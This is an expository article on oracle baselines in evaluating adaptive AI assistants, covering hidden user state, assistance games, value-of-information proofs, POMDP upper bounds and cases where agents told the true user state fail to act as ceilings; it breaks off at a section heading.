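# Oracle access to hidden user state in the evaluation of adaptive assistants

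## What is an oracle baseline, and what does it know about the user?

An oracle baseline is a comparison agent that evaluators give information the AI assistant being tested lacks. When the assistant is meant to adapt to its user, this information is usually the user's actual goals, preferences, knowledge, and patience. Evaluators often treat the oracle's score as the highest any assistant could reach, and the gap between that score and an assistant's as a measure of how poorly the assistant understands its users. Both interpretations are valid only under conditions that many experiments do not meet.

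A travel question shows why such a comparison is useful. *AdaptArena* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) tests web agents, which are language models that operate a browser. In one sample task, the user asks how long it takes to get from Carnegie Mellon University to the University of Pittsburgh, without mentioning that they drive everywhere. An agent that doesn't know this might leave the map's route on walking and report the walking time, which is the wrong answer for this user. More skill with the map would not have helped. Another agent might infer from earlier sessions that the user drives, but still report the walking time because its click on the car icon didn't register. Shin and colleagues also found failures of this second kind. For example, an agent may work out that a shopper wants products in alphabetical order, but then keep revisiting the same pages, miss its clicks or fail to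 stop once it has the answer. Their automatic checker marks each task only as a success or a failure, so an agent that lacked the fact gets the same mark as one that knew it but missed the click.

An oracle baseline helps distinguish failures caused by missing information about the user from failures in carrying out the task. The evaluator repeats the task with one added line that supplies the missing fact, such as that the user prefers to drive. If the agent failed only because it lacked that fact, it should now succeed. The added line won't fix other problems, such as a click that fails to register. In *AdaptArena*, the best agent's success rate rose from 15.62% to 82.92% when it received the relevant preference.

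### Hidden state, belief and policy

The fact that this user drives is part of the *hidden user state*, the facts about a user that determine which help is good and that the assistant cannot observe directly. An *observation* is anything the assistant sees, such as the request, a click or a correction. The assistant can use its observations to form a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible hidden states. After three sessions in which the user chose the car, it might put 90% on driving and divide the rest between cycling and walking. A *policy* is a rule for what the assistant does given what it has seen so far. A language model that maps a prompt straight to an action has a policy, even if it contains no explicit belief.

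*A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email client that suggests replies and sorts messages. The client cannot directly observe whether its user cares most about urgent work or about friends, so it has to infer this from what the user does with the inbox and choose its help accordingly.

Evaluators can give an oracle the user's true state only if they know it, and they usually know it because they wrote it for a *simulated user*, a program or language model that plays a user. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, wrote short persona descriptions, including one of a 36-year-old who grew up with classic platform games, and had a language model choose between pairs of responses as the person described would. Shin and colleagues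 defined ten personas, each with a preference in each of twelve categories, and had a language model browse as those personas to produce 120 past sessions. They then removed every explicit preference from the new requests that the tested agents received. When Pădurean and colleagues later recruited 960 human participants, they compared their method with a simpler rival and with random choice, but not with the oracle from their simulated experiments.

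The *expected score* of a policy is its average score over possible users and the chance events of the interaction. Suppose 70 of every 100 test users drive and 30 cycle. A correct travel time earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. If the assistant has no history of the users and can't ask how they travel, its best policy is to give everyone the driving time, which has an expected score of 0.7.

### The assistance game

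Decision theorists describe problems of this kind as *partially observable Markov decision processes*, or POMDPs. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward for what happens. At each step, the agent sees the state and picks an action. In the partially observable version, the agent gets only observations that depend on the state, and it has to act on its belief about the state given those observations. Actions can therefore be useful for the information they provide as well as the reward they earn. For example, a question to the user may earn no reward by itself but still improve the agent's later choices.

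An *assistance game* adds the user as a second player. The user and the assistant act in a shared environment and have the same objective, but only the user knows what that objective is. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, write the expected score of a pair of policies, $\pi_H$ for the human and $\pi_R$ for the assistant, as

$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\right].$$

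Here $s_t$ is the visible state of the environment at step $t$, $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the two players' actions, $R$ is their shared reward, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The hidden part, $\theta$, is drawn at random from a known distribution at the start. The human's policy may depend on $\theta$, but the assistant's may depend only on $h_t$, the history of states and actions up to that point.

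In the experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues, a human and an assistant build a house in Minecraft, and $\theta$ is the house the human has in mind, one of more than $10^{400}$ possibilities. Each block that either player correctly places or removes earns a point, and each mistake loses one. The assistant needs little knowledge of $\theta$ to finish digging a foundation after watching the human mark it out, but the final decorations require details that only the human knows. How much an assistant loses by not seeing the user's state therefore depends on the task as well as the user.

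Once the human's policy is fixed, the assistant's side of the game becomes a POMDP, a result that Laidlaw and colleagues credit to Shah and colleagues (2020). A simulated user is such a fixed policy, so the mathematics of POMDPs applies directly to most tests of adaptive assistants. The game assumes that $\theta$ stays the same throughout, but some facts about a user, such as their patience, change along the way. The general POMDP describes these facts better because its hidden state can change at every step.

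### What each comparison agent receives

Researchers have used the name "oracle" for several comparison agents that have very different amounts of information. Some of the clearest examples come from tests without a user in the ordinary sense. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent negotiates a single price, and the hidden state is the worst price its counterpart would accept, the counterpart's urgency, and whether the counterpart's stance is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. In the supply-chain test *STOCKTAKE* (2026), the hidden state is six independent factors in the world that change from week to week.

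| What the agent receives besides the task | Example | Role in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | "No Profile" in Shin and colleagues | Floor |
| The interaction history | The retrieval agent of Shin and colleagues; the Bayes filter in *STOCKTAKE* | Assistant under test; same-information reference |
| The exact posterior | "Oracle-posterior" in Zhang and colleagues | Same evidence, with the inference already done |
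| The full profile or state | "User-Centric" in Shin and colleagues; "revealed-type" in Zhang and colleagues | Oracle condition |
| The one relevant preference | "Oracle" in Shin and colleagues | Oracle condition, with the selection already done |
| The true state and all future random events | A calculation in hindsight | Clairvoyant bound |

The *exact posterior* is the correct belief about the user's hidden state, computed from the simulator's own probabilities and the interaction so far. An agent that receives it does not have to do the inference itself, but it gets no evidence beyond the history and remains as uncertain as that evidence warrants. Computing the exact posterior requires access to the simulator's probabilities, which is one reason it appears in a negotiation test with a fully specified counterpart and is hard to supply for a user played by a language model.

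A *same-information reference* is a strong policy that sees only what the assistant sees and updates its belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. The one in *STOCKTAKE* revises its probabilities for the six factors each week, using the same observations that go into the language model's prompt. It then samples about 200 possible futures from that belief, calculates the cost of each action on a short menu across all of them, and takes the cheapest. *STOCKTAKE* calls this policy an oracle, although it never reads the hidden state, and a reader who assumed it did would misinterpret the gap between it and the assistant.

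The best model in *AdaptArena* completed 68.33% of tasks with all of a user's preferences in its prompt, and the 82.92% already mentioned with only the preference the task called for. Agents given the full profile have to find the relevant preference among the others, and they sometimes pick the wrong one. An ideal reasoner would not need the shorter prompt, because the full profile contains the same preference and the task makes clear which one applies.

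Some comparison agents fall between these levels of access. Shin and colleagues also tested a "reconstructed profile", which a strong language model wrote after reading the simulated user's past actions and reasoning. The simulated user's instructions included its preference, so its reasoning partly revealed that preference. The reconstructed profiles recovered 51.67% of the true preferences on average, and Shin and colleagues describe the baseline as semi-privileged.

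The most informed agent knows both the user's state and the future. For the travel question, it would know that the user drives and that an accident will close the road in ten minutes. The *clairvoyant bound* is the score this agent could reach. It is looser than a bound based on knowing the user's state alone, because the agent can also foresee events that no knowledge of the user could predict.

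### The state oracle and the oracle condition

The word "oracle" also has two meanings. A *state oracle* is the theoretical best policy for an agent that sees the true hidden state. In the notation of the assistance game, it has the highest expected score of all policies whose actions may depend on both $h_t$ and $\theta$. Researchers can compute it for small problems, but not for a browser or an open conversation. An *oracle condition* is an agent that is actually tested and receives the true state, for example as a sentence in its prompt. It may not make the best use of that information.

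With the 70 drivers and 30 cyclists, the state oracle gives every user the right time and scores 1. A real agent that receives each user's preference but misreads the map one time in five scores 0.8. If it misread the map half the time, it would score 0.5, which is less than the 0.7 of an assistant that has no information about the individual user but reads the map perfectly. The theoretical guarantee, proved in the next section, applies to the state oracle, and it applies to an oracle condition only to the extent that the agent in it acts as well as the state oracle would.

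The oracle in Pădurean and colleagues' simulated experiments comes closer to the ideal than most because the task is so narrow. It uses explicit knowledge of the user to pick the most useful response from a fixed pool of 20 texts or 40 images. When the user's utilities are known exactly, no method limited to that pool can score higher on them, though a system that can produce new responses could.

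Even in theory, an oracle needs a careful definition when there are two players. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, define an "oracle value" for an assistance game in which the robot knows the goal as well as the human does. The two choose their actions jointly, so the oracle value assumes that the human also plays perfectly. Tests with a simulated user instead hold the user's behaviour fixed, even if it is clumsy. The state oracle for such a test is the best partner for that particular user, and it can score well below the joint optimum.

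### Origins

The idea of valuing perfect knowledge comes from the economics of decisions. Ronald Howard (1966), in *Information Value Theory*, argued that removing or reducing any uncertainty can have a numerical value. In his best-known example, a construction firm bids for a contract without seeing its rivals' bids, and a clairvoyant offers to reveal the lowest of them. The firm could then bid just below it, or stay out if the price would not cover its costs. The *value of perfect information* is the expected score of the best policy that knows the state minus that of the best policy that does not. For a firm that is indifferent to risk, this is also the most the clairvoyant could charge. In the travel example, the value is 1 minus 0.7, or 0.3. Howard had forerunners. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites Schlaifer (1959) for the version measured in money and Raiffa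 and Schlaifer (1961) for the one measured in expected utility. Despite the name, Howard's clairvoyant is closer to a state oracle than to the clairvoyant bound, because the firm learns the lowest rival bid but remains uncertain about its own building costs.

Researchers on POMDPs arrived at the fully informed agent for a more practical reason, because planning over visible states takes less computing time than planning over beliefs. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs*, a survey posted online in 2014, credits Littman and colleagues (1995) with two shortcuts based on this difference. The first solves the problem as if the agent could always see the state, then averages the resulting values over the belief. The second, known as QMDP, makes the agent choose its present action under uncertainty but assumes that all uncertainty disappears one step later. For the travel question, which allows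 a single action, the first shortcut gives 1 and the second gives 0.7. Both give upper bounds on what an agent that cannot see the state can achieve. They are quick to compute, but *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) notes that the QMDP bound tends to be loose.

According to Gori and colleagues, Fern and colleagues proposed the POMDP as a general decision-theoretic model of assistance, with everyday physical activities such as hand-washing in mind, where people differ and sensors are imperfect. Laidlaw and colleagues trace the assistance game to that work, which they date to 2014, and to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016). The first used the name "hidden-goal MDP" and the second "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have since applied the QMDP approximation to the two-player game, assuming that the robot is uncertain about the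 goal now but will have learned it by the next phase. They call the approximation optimistic and rarely tight in typical POMDPs, but prove that it is exact for a class of games in which one well-chosen human action reveals the goal.

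## Why does knowing the user's state set an upper bound?

An agent that sees the user's state can always ignore it, so it can do at least as well as any assistant that doesn't see the state. It does better whenever the extra knowledge would improve its choices. A state oracle's score is therefore an upper bound, provided that the oracle and the assistant face the same task under the same conditions.

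Suppose an assistant has learned from past users that 60% want a brief answer to a question and 40% want a detailed one, but it can't tell which the current user wants. An answer of the right length scores 10, and one of the wrong length scores 2. If the assistant always answers briefly, its expected score is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8. If it always answers in detail, its expected score is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2, so the brief answer is the better guess. The state oracle is given each user's preference, so it always picks the right length and scores 10.

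### The proof

Let $z$ stand for the hidden user state and $p(z)$ for the probability that a user is in that state. Write $V(\pi,z)$ for the expected score of policy $\pi$ with a user in state $z$. An assistant that can't see $z$ has to use one policy for everybody, so its expected score is an average over the users it might meet:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_z p(z)\,V(\pi,z).$$

For each $z$, some policy does best with users in that state. Call its score $V^*(z)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi',z)$. By definition $V(\pi,z)\le V^*(z)$ for every $z$, and averaging both sides over users gives

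$$J(\pi)\le\sum_z p(z)\,V^*(z).$$

The right-hand side is the expected score of the state oracle, which is given $z$ and can follow the best policy for it. In the example, always answering briefly scores 10 with one kind of user and 2 with the other, while the best policy for each kind scores 10.

The inequality holds for every policy that can't see $z$, so it also holds for the best of them:

$$\max_\pi\sum_z p(z)\,V(\pi,z)\;\le\;\sum_z p(z)\max_\pi V(\pi,z).$$

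Both sides contain the same users, policies and scores, and differ only in the order of the maximum and the sum. The assistant chooses one policy for all users on the left, while the oracle chooses a policy for each user on the right.

The difference between the two sides is the value of perfect information, which is 10 − 6.8 = 3.2 in the example. It can't be negative, and it is zero exactly when a single policy is best for every user. This would happen if a short summary with the details underneath scored 10 with everybody, or if all users specified the answer length they wanted in their requests.

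The value of perfect information depends on how much users differ and how much those differences affect the score. If a share $p$ of users wants a brief answer, the value is 8 times the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. This is 4 when users are evenly split, but only 0.4 when 95% of them want the same thing. It would also be 0.4 with the original 60–40 split if an answer of the wrong length scored 9 instead of 2. An assistant can therefore score close to the oracle without understanding its users at all if the evaluator has chosen very similar users or a score that hardly depends on their preferences.

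### What the proof assumes

The argument relies on five conditions, and an experiment can break any of them:

1. The oracle acts optimally on what it sees, because $V^*(z)$ is a maximum. An agent that knows the user wants a brief answer and rambles anyway does not earn $V^*(z)$.
2. The oracle has every observation and every action that the assistant has, in addition to $z$. Otherwise it can't copy the assistant's policy. An agent that receives a user profile in place of the conversation has lost something as well as gained something.
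3. A user in state $z$ responds to the same actions in the same way, whichever agent performs them.
4. The same objective scores both agents, including any charge for the user's time.
5. The evaluator compares expected scores, over the same distribution of users.

The proof makes no assumption about how the assistant reasons, so the assistant may have no explicit belief about the user, hold a badly mistaken one, or choose its actions at random. The user doesn't have to be rational or truthful, because $V(\pi,z)$ is the score that a policy earns with that user, however the user behaves. The oracle also doesn't need to know $p(z)$, since it can choose the best policy for each user without knowing how common such users are.

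### One question to the user

Now suppose the assistant asks one question about length before it answers. It loses 1 point for asking, because the question takes up the user's time, and users reply correctly 90% of the time. Out of 100 users, 60 want a brief answer, and 54 of them say so while 6 say the opposite. Of the 40 who want a detailed answer, 36 say so and 4 don't. The assistant therefore gets the reply "brief" from 58 users, of whom 54 mean it (93%), and "detailed" from 42, of whom 36 mean it (86%). Its best action in both cases is to follow the reply, which gives 90 of the 100 users the length they want. This earns an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 points, or 8.2 after the 1-point penalty.

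| Policy | Expected score | Gap to the state oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer in detail | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Always answer briefly | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| Ask, then follow the reply | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| State oracle | 10 | 0 |

The remaining 1.8 is the point lost by asking the question plus the 0.8 lost to wrong replies, since one user in ten gets an answer worth 8 points less. No assistant in this setting can recover any of it. A more capable language model would face the same choice between guessing and asking, and would get the same unreliable replies. If an assistant always answers briefly and scores 3.2 below the oracle, only 1.4 of that gap is the assistant's shortcoming.

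The option to ask also lowers the value of perfect information, which is the difference between the oracle's score and the score of the best policy that doesn't know the state. The oracle has no reason to ask, so its score stays at 10. The best score without knowing the state rises from 6.8 to 8.2, so the value of perfect information falls from 3.2 to 1.8.

The oracle's score would stay at 10 however hard the state was to learn. An ordinary assistant could also reach 10 if asking carried no penalty and every reply were correct. If the penalty were more than 2.4, asking would no longer help, and the best possible score would drop back to 6.8. The same would happen if only 60% of replies were correct. Out of 100 users, 24 would then say "detailed" correctly and another 24 would say it by mistake, so the reply would give the assistant no reason to abandon its original guess.

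### Interactions with many steps

If the user's state stays the same throughout a conversation, the proof still works, because $V(\pi,z)$ can be the total score over any number of steps. States that change, such as patience, need a slightly more general argument. Brown, Smith and Sun (2010), in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, give one for any sequence of decisions under uncertainty, with examples from inventory control and option pricing, where the unknown facts are about a market. They compare two decision makers, one of whom knows at least as much as the other at every step. The better informed one can use any policy the other can, and so can do at least as well.

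The same reasoning applies to an oracle that sees only part of the state. An agent that knows how expert the user is, but not how patient, still gives an upper bound if it also has the assistant's observations and acts optimally on everything it knows. This bound is at least as tight as the one from an oracle that sees both.

*Sequential Stochastic Optimization in Separable Learning Environments* (2021) applies the argument to a hidden state that changes over time. The better informed decision maker observes everything the original one does, plus the current and past values of the hidden state, so its problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. The solution gives a lower bound rather than an upper one because the objective is minimised.

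An assistant for design tasks shows how the two problems differ. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models an assistant that proposes changes to a design, which the user accepts or rejects. The hidden $z$ covers the user's preferences and how quickly proposals become hard for the user to judge as they depart from the current design. Given $z$, the assistant knows how likely the user is to accept each proposal, and it can plan as in any Markov decision process. Without $z$, it has to update its belief about the user by Bayes' rule after each response, so each proposal affects both what it learns and what happens to the design. The paper proves that, under its model's assumptions, the assistant learns most about the user's difficulty in judging from a proposal the user will probably reject. In a longer interaction, an assistant without $z$ may therefore do well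 to give up some immediate progress by making such a proposal, as with the question that loses it 1 point. The state oracle already knows $z$, so it has nothing to learn from the proposal.

The total number of points lost to learning the user's preference depends on how long the information stays useful. Suppose the user in the example makes ten requests in a row, always wants the same length, and makes that length clear after the first answer. The best assistant asks once, scoring 8.2 on the first request and 10 on each of the other nine. Its total is 98.2 against the oracle's 100, an average gap of 0.18 per request. If the user instead forms a new preference for every request, the assistant has to ask every time and ends with 82. The oracle scores 100 in both cases, so its score alone doesn't indicate how close an assistant can get.

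### Bounds between the state oracle and the true optimum

The brief-or-detailed problem is small enough to solve by hand, but the best policy for a POMDP is usually too hard to compute. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, tested methods on a robot with six actions and eight possible observations in a 20-room maze, and even there the exact methods he tried failed to find the optimum. Researchers therefore compute upper bounds by solving an easier problem, in which the agent learns more about the state than it really would.

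The *fully observed bound*, which Hauskrecht traces to Åström (1965), treats the state as visible throughout. In an assistance problem with a fixed user, this bound is the state oracle's expected score. QMDP, from *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995), hides the state for the present action and treats it as visible afterwards. Hauskrecht's *fast informed bound* delays the information by one more step. When the agent chooses its next action, it learns what the state was when it took the last one, and must infer the current state from that and its latest observation.

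He proves that the three always come in the same order:

$$V_{\text{true}}\le V_{\text{fast informed}}\le V_{\text{QMDP}}\le V_{\text{fully observed}}.$$

The proof repeats the exchange of maximum and sum that gave the oracle bound. Let $b(s)$ be the agent's belief, $\rho(s,a)$ the immediate score of action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s',o\mid s,a)$ the probability that the next state is $s'$ and the agent observes $o$. Let $\alpha$ range over plans for the remaining steps, with $\alpha(s')$ the expected score of a plan that starts in $s'$. One step of each calculation is then

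$$\begin{aligned}
\text{true:}\quad&\max_a\Big[\sum_s b(s)\rho(s,a)+\gamma\sum_o\max_\alpha\sum_s\sum_{s'}b(s)P(s',o\mid s,a)\,\alpha(s')\Big]\\
\text{fast informed:}\quad&\max_a\sum_s b(s)\Big[\rho(s,a)+\gamma\sum_o\max_\alpha\sum_{s'}P(s',o\mid s,a)\,\alpha(s')\Big]\\
\text{QMDP:}\quad&\max_a\sum_s b(s)\Big[\rho(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_\alpha\alpha(s')\Big]\\
\text{fully observed:}\quad&\sum_s b(s)\max_a\Big[\rho(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_\alpha\alpha(s')\Big].
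\end{aligned}$$

In the first line, the agent picks a plan after it observes $o$ and must use that plan whatever state it was in. The fast informed bound moves the maximum over plans inside the sum over $s$, so the plan can depend on the previous state. QMDP moves it inside the sum over $s'$ as well, so the plan can also depend on the new state. The fully observed bound also moves the choice of the present action inside the sum over $s$. Each move gives the agent more freedom, so the value can only stay the same or rise.

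Two small problems show how far apart the bounds can be. One is the brief-or-detailed problem with its single question, and the other is a guessing game from *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, in which the hidden state belongs to the environment. In the game, the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability and earns 1 for naming the state correctly and 0 otherwise. It can also wait, which gives it no information and has a 20% chance of switching the state. The figures below use a discount factor of 0.9 for the guessing game and no discounting for the brief-or-detailed problem.

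| Calculation | What the agent learns, and when | Brief or detailed | Guessing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully observed | The current state, before every action | 10 | 1 |
| QMDP | The current state, from the second action on | 9 | 0.9 |
| Fast informed | The previous state, from the second action on | 9 | 0.72 |
| True optimum | Only its observations | 8.2 | 0.5 |

In the brief-or-detailed problem, QMDP subtracts 1 for the question and then treats the user's preference as known, which gives 9. It ignores how reliable the reply is, so it would give the same 9 if users replied at random, even though asking would then be worth only 5.8. The fast informed bound also gives 9 here. The preference doesn't change between the question and the answer, so an agent that learns what the user wanted a moment ago also knows what the user wants now. The two bounds are therefore equal whenever the hidden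 state is a stable trait and the agent sees everything else.

The QMDP and fast informed bounds differ when the state can change. After waiting once in the guessing game, the QMDP agent would know the current state and always name it correctly. The fast informed agent would know only the earlier state, which is still the current one with probability 0.8. Both calculations give waiting a higher value than guessing, even though a real agent gains nothing by waiting. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* gets closer to the true value of 0.5 by delaying the information further, which takes more computation.

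### Knowing the future as well

The state oracle can't predict chance events. In the brief-or-detailed problem, suppose that one in five of the users who want a detailed answer gets a phone call and has to leave. For the users who leave, a brief answer would score 10 and a detailed one 2. The state oracle is given what each user wants but not who will get a call, so it gives a detailed answer to everyone who wants one and averages 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 with them. Its expected score over all users falls from 10 to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8.4 = 9.36.

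An agent that also foresaw the calls would still score 10. This is the clairvoyant bound. If $\omega$ stands for everything uncertain, both the user's state and all later chance events, and $r(a,\omega)$ is the total score of a sequence of actions $a$, the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a r(a,\omega)\Big].$$

This bound takes the maximum for each outcome of all the chance events and then averages, so it is at least as high as the state oracle's score. The 0.64 difference between them in the example is unrelated to how well an agent understands the user.

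The same distinction arises in retailing, where the hidden state belongs to the market. Brown and Smith (2022), in a review also titled *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, consider a shop that decides which products to display without knowing how demand is distributed. A better-informed shop might know the distribution but not how many customers will come for each product, which corresponds to the state oracle, or it might know every future sale in advance. Brown and Smith find that bounds based on knowing the future are often quite weak unless the calculation includes a penalty for using the extra information. Balseiro and Brown (2019) explain that knowing all future events is very valuable in many problems, so an agent with that knowledge scores far above any policy without it.

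Researchers use the clairvoyant bound anyway because it is easy to estimate. Once a computer has drawn one complete set of events, no uncertainty remains, and finding the best actions is an ordinary optimisation problem. Averaging the results over many draws gives an estimate of the bound. The bound also isn't loose in every problem. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Sampled Information Relaxation Dual Bounds* (2017), the version without penalties was simple to implement and could be quite effective on a ride-sharing problem.

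The clairvoyant bound equals the state oracle's score when no later chance event affects the result. *Leveraging Experience in Lazy Search* (Bhardwaj, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) studies a robot that looks for the shortest open route and has to check the segments of each candidate route for obstacles. Its "clairvoyant oracle" is told at the start which segments are blocked, and checks only the smallest set of blocked segments that rules out every shorter route. Because the obstacles don't move, knowing the state of the world means knowing the result of every future check. The same is true of the original brief-or-detailed problem, without the phone calls, where both bounds are 10.

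Chance events also explain how an assistant can beat the state oracle in a single episode. Suppose the user wants a detailed answer and the phone rings. The oracle gives the detailed answer and scores 2, while an assistant that always answers briefly scores 10. This happens with 8% of users. Another 32% want a detailed answer and have time to read it, and with them the oracle scores 8 points higher. The two agents tie with the remaining 60%. The bound applies only to the average score over all users, which is 9.36 for the oracle and 7.44 for the other assistant.

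A small test can still rank the two agents in the wrong order. When both face the same ten randomly drawn users, the assistant that always answers briefly outscores the state oracle in about 6% of tests. With 100 users this would almost never happen. The clairvoyant agent can't lose an episode to luck, because it chooses the best actions for each sequence of events separately.

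## When does an agent that is told the truth fail to be an upper bound?

An agent that receives the user's true state can still score below an ordinary assistant if the experiment violates any of the five conditions behind the proof. The agent may misuse what it knows, pursue a different objective from the one the evaluator scores, lack part of the conversation, or face users who behave differently. In some experiments, the "ceiling" is instead too high because it includes gains unrelated to knowing the user.

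### An oracle that searches every option

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference*, built several oracles of very different quality to test a method called HARP. HARP directs agents that each have a private "persona", which determines how they react to instructions. The hidden state therefore belongs to the agents HARP directs rather than to a user.

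For each agent, HARP keeps a belief over a fixed list of personas, stored as numbers outside any language model's prompt. At the start of an episode it draws one persona per agent from these beliefs and finds the joint assignment that would be best if the draws were right. Once the agents have reacted, it updates each belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{k+1}(\theta)\propto b_k(\theta)\prod_h q(a_h\mid c_h,\theta).$$

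Here $b_k(\theta)$ is the probability of persona $\theta$ before episode $k$, and $q(a_h\mid c_h,\theta)$ is the probability that an agent with that persona reacts with $a_h$ in situation $c_h$ at turn $h$. The variant HARP+ favours assignments whose predicted rewards differ between the candidate personas, because these reveal more about the agents.

In the public-goods game, HARP tells each of three agents how much to contribute to a common pot. Each agent has one of four personas, and the five contribution levels allow 125 joint assignments. Before the game, a language model produced 1,500 ratings of how satisfied each persona would be in each seat under each assignment. The agents' reactions during the game come from the same ratings, with a little random noise added. The oracle looks up the ratings for the true personas and picks the best of the 125 assignments. No other way of choosing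 assignments can do better on average, because the oracle compares every option using the numbers that determine the score.

Over 20 episodes, HARP+ finished between 0.16 and 0.43 points behind this oracle, depending on which language model supplied the ratings. A version of the same loop that kept its belief as text fell 14 to 51 times further behind. HARP+ plans by the same exhaustive search as the oracle, so its loss comes from starting without the personas and from the way it learns them. In the text version, a language model also chooses the assignments, so its loss includes the effect of bad assignments as well as inaccurate beliefs.

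### An oracle with another objective

Haggling, another test-bed in Shi and colleagues' study, is a negotiation between a buyer and a seller. The options are again few enough to search completely, but the first oracle looks for the outcome with the highest joint welfare, which is not an upper bound on what one side can earn.

Suppose a seller would accept 40 for an item that is worth 100 to the buyer. A sale at any price in between creates a joint gain of 60, because the price only determines how the two split it. An oracle that maximizes joint welfare could therefore pick any of these prices. It might choose 70, which gives the buyer a gain of 30. A buyer's agent that negotiates a price of 50 gives the buyer a gain of 50, which is 20 more than under the oracle, even though the agent has no information that the oracle lacks.

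Shi and colleagues therefore ran a second search that maximised the payoff of the side under test. No method beat this oracle, and HARP+ matched it exactly in five of the nine Haggling set-ups. Someone evaluating an assistant could make the same mistake by telling the oracle to satisfy the user but deducting points for each question it asks. The oracle might then ask questions that please the user but lower its score below the assistant's.

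### An agent that doesn't benefit from the truth

Exhaustive search is impossible when the agent can say anything. SOTOPIA-Hard has 14 role-played scenarios in which two characters with private goals discuss, for example, a second-hand sale or a donation. A language model scores each conversation on seven dimensions. For their oracle condition, Shi and colleagues gave the agent its partner's persona and let it hold the conversation once. They state that this agent is not a strict upper bound, and its scores support this.

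| Language model | Best agent without the persona | Agent with the persona, one run | Agent with the persona, best of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.313 | 3.294 | 3.712 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 3.000 | 2.920 | 3.467 |

With both models, at least one agent without the persona outscored the agent that had it. The differences are only 0.02 and 0.08, which chance could easily produce. Standard errors from a later run by Shi and colleagues imply that scores for single conversations vary by roughly 0.5 to 0.7 points, so an average over 70 conversations has a standard error of about 0.07. The scores therefore don't show that the persona did harm, but they also don't support treating the informed agent as an upper bound.

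The persona may not have helped because the label was crude. SOTOPIA has no labels for the four persona classes that HARP uses, so Shi and colleagues derived the "true" one by matching keywords in the character's full profile. The score may also depend little on the persona. According to the results in *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), the overall score is the average of seven dimensions, only one of which measures how far the character achieved its goal. An agent that used the persona to gain a full point on that dimension would raise its overall score by only 0.14. Or the language model may have had useful information and failed to act on it. The total score isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

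The comparison also breaks the condition that every method faces the same partner. The method under test played both characters, so changing the method also changed the other side of the conversation.

HARP+'s results on SOTOPIA-Hard are not evidence about Bayesian updating. Shi and colleagues found that their program had looked for the partner's messages in the wrong place, so the beliefs never changed. When they fixed it and reran three families of scenarios with GPT-5.4-nano, the beliefs did change, but HARP+ still scored 0.10 to 0.46 below the best earlier rival.

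Shin and colleagues' web agents did worse with the user's whole profile than with only the relevant preference from it, which is clearer evidence that agents can use true information poorly.

### The best of five runs

The last column of the table looks more like a ceiling. For it, Shi and colleagues had the informed agent hold five separate conversations and kept the one the judge scored highest. Across the four language models they tested, the kept conversations averaged 3.540, while the best method without the persona averaged 3.110. The difference of 0.43 should not be attributed to knowledge of the partner, because the agent in the last column has the same information as the one beside it, which scored 0.42 lower with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.55 lower with GPT-5.4-nano.

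The highest of several random scores is on average above their mean. If single runs have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ and follow a normal distribution, the expected best of $n$ independent runs is

$$\mu+\sigma e_n,\qquad e_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,n\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability of a value below $x$. In the integral, one run scores $x$, the other $n-1$ score less, and any of the $n$ runs could be the highest. The result is 0.56 for two runs, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. It keeps growing, so an evaluator can raise this kind of ceiling at will by paying for more runs.

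Suppose the persona were worthless, and every agent averaged 3.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The best of five runs would then average about 3.47, so an evaluator who allowed only the oracle five runs would find a gap of 0.47 even though the information had no value. For the two models in the table, standard deviations of 0.36 and 0.47 would be enough to produce the whole increase from one run to the best of five. Those figures are below the spread of 0.5 to 0.7 between conversations, but part of that spread comes from differences between scenarios, which don't affect repeated runs of one scenario.

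Some of the winning conversations may be better, and others may just have been scored generously. If half of the variance in scores came from the judge, independently scoring each winner again would remove half of the increase on average. The other half would be a real improvement, but the agent got it by trying five times and choosing afterwards, which an assistant that talks to its user once can't do. The procedure also doesn't guarantee an upper bound, since five attempts by a poor agent can all be worse than one attempt by a good one. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference between their two SOTOPIA oracles to the search over conversations and the variability of the judge, rather than to persona information alone.

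### A profile in place of the conversation

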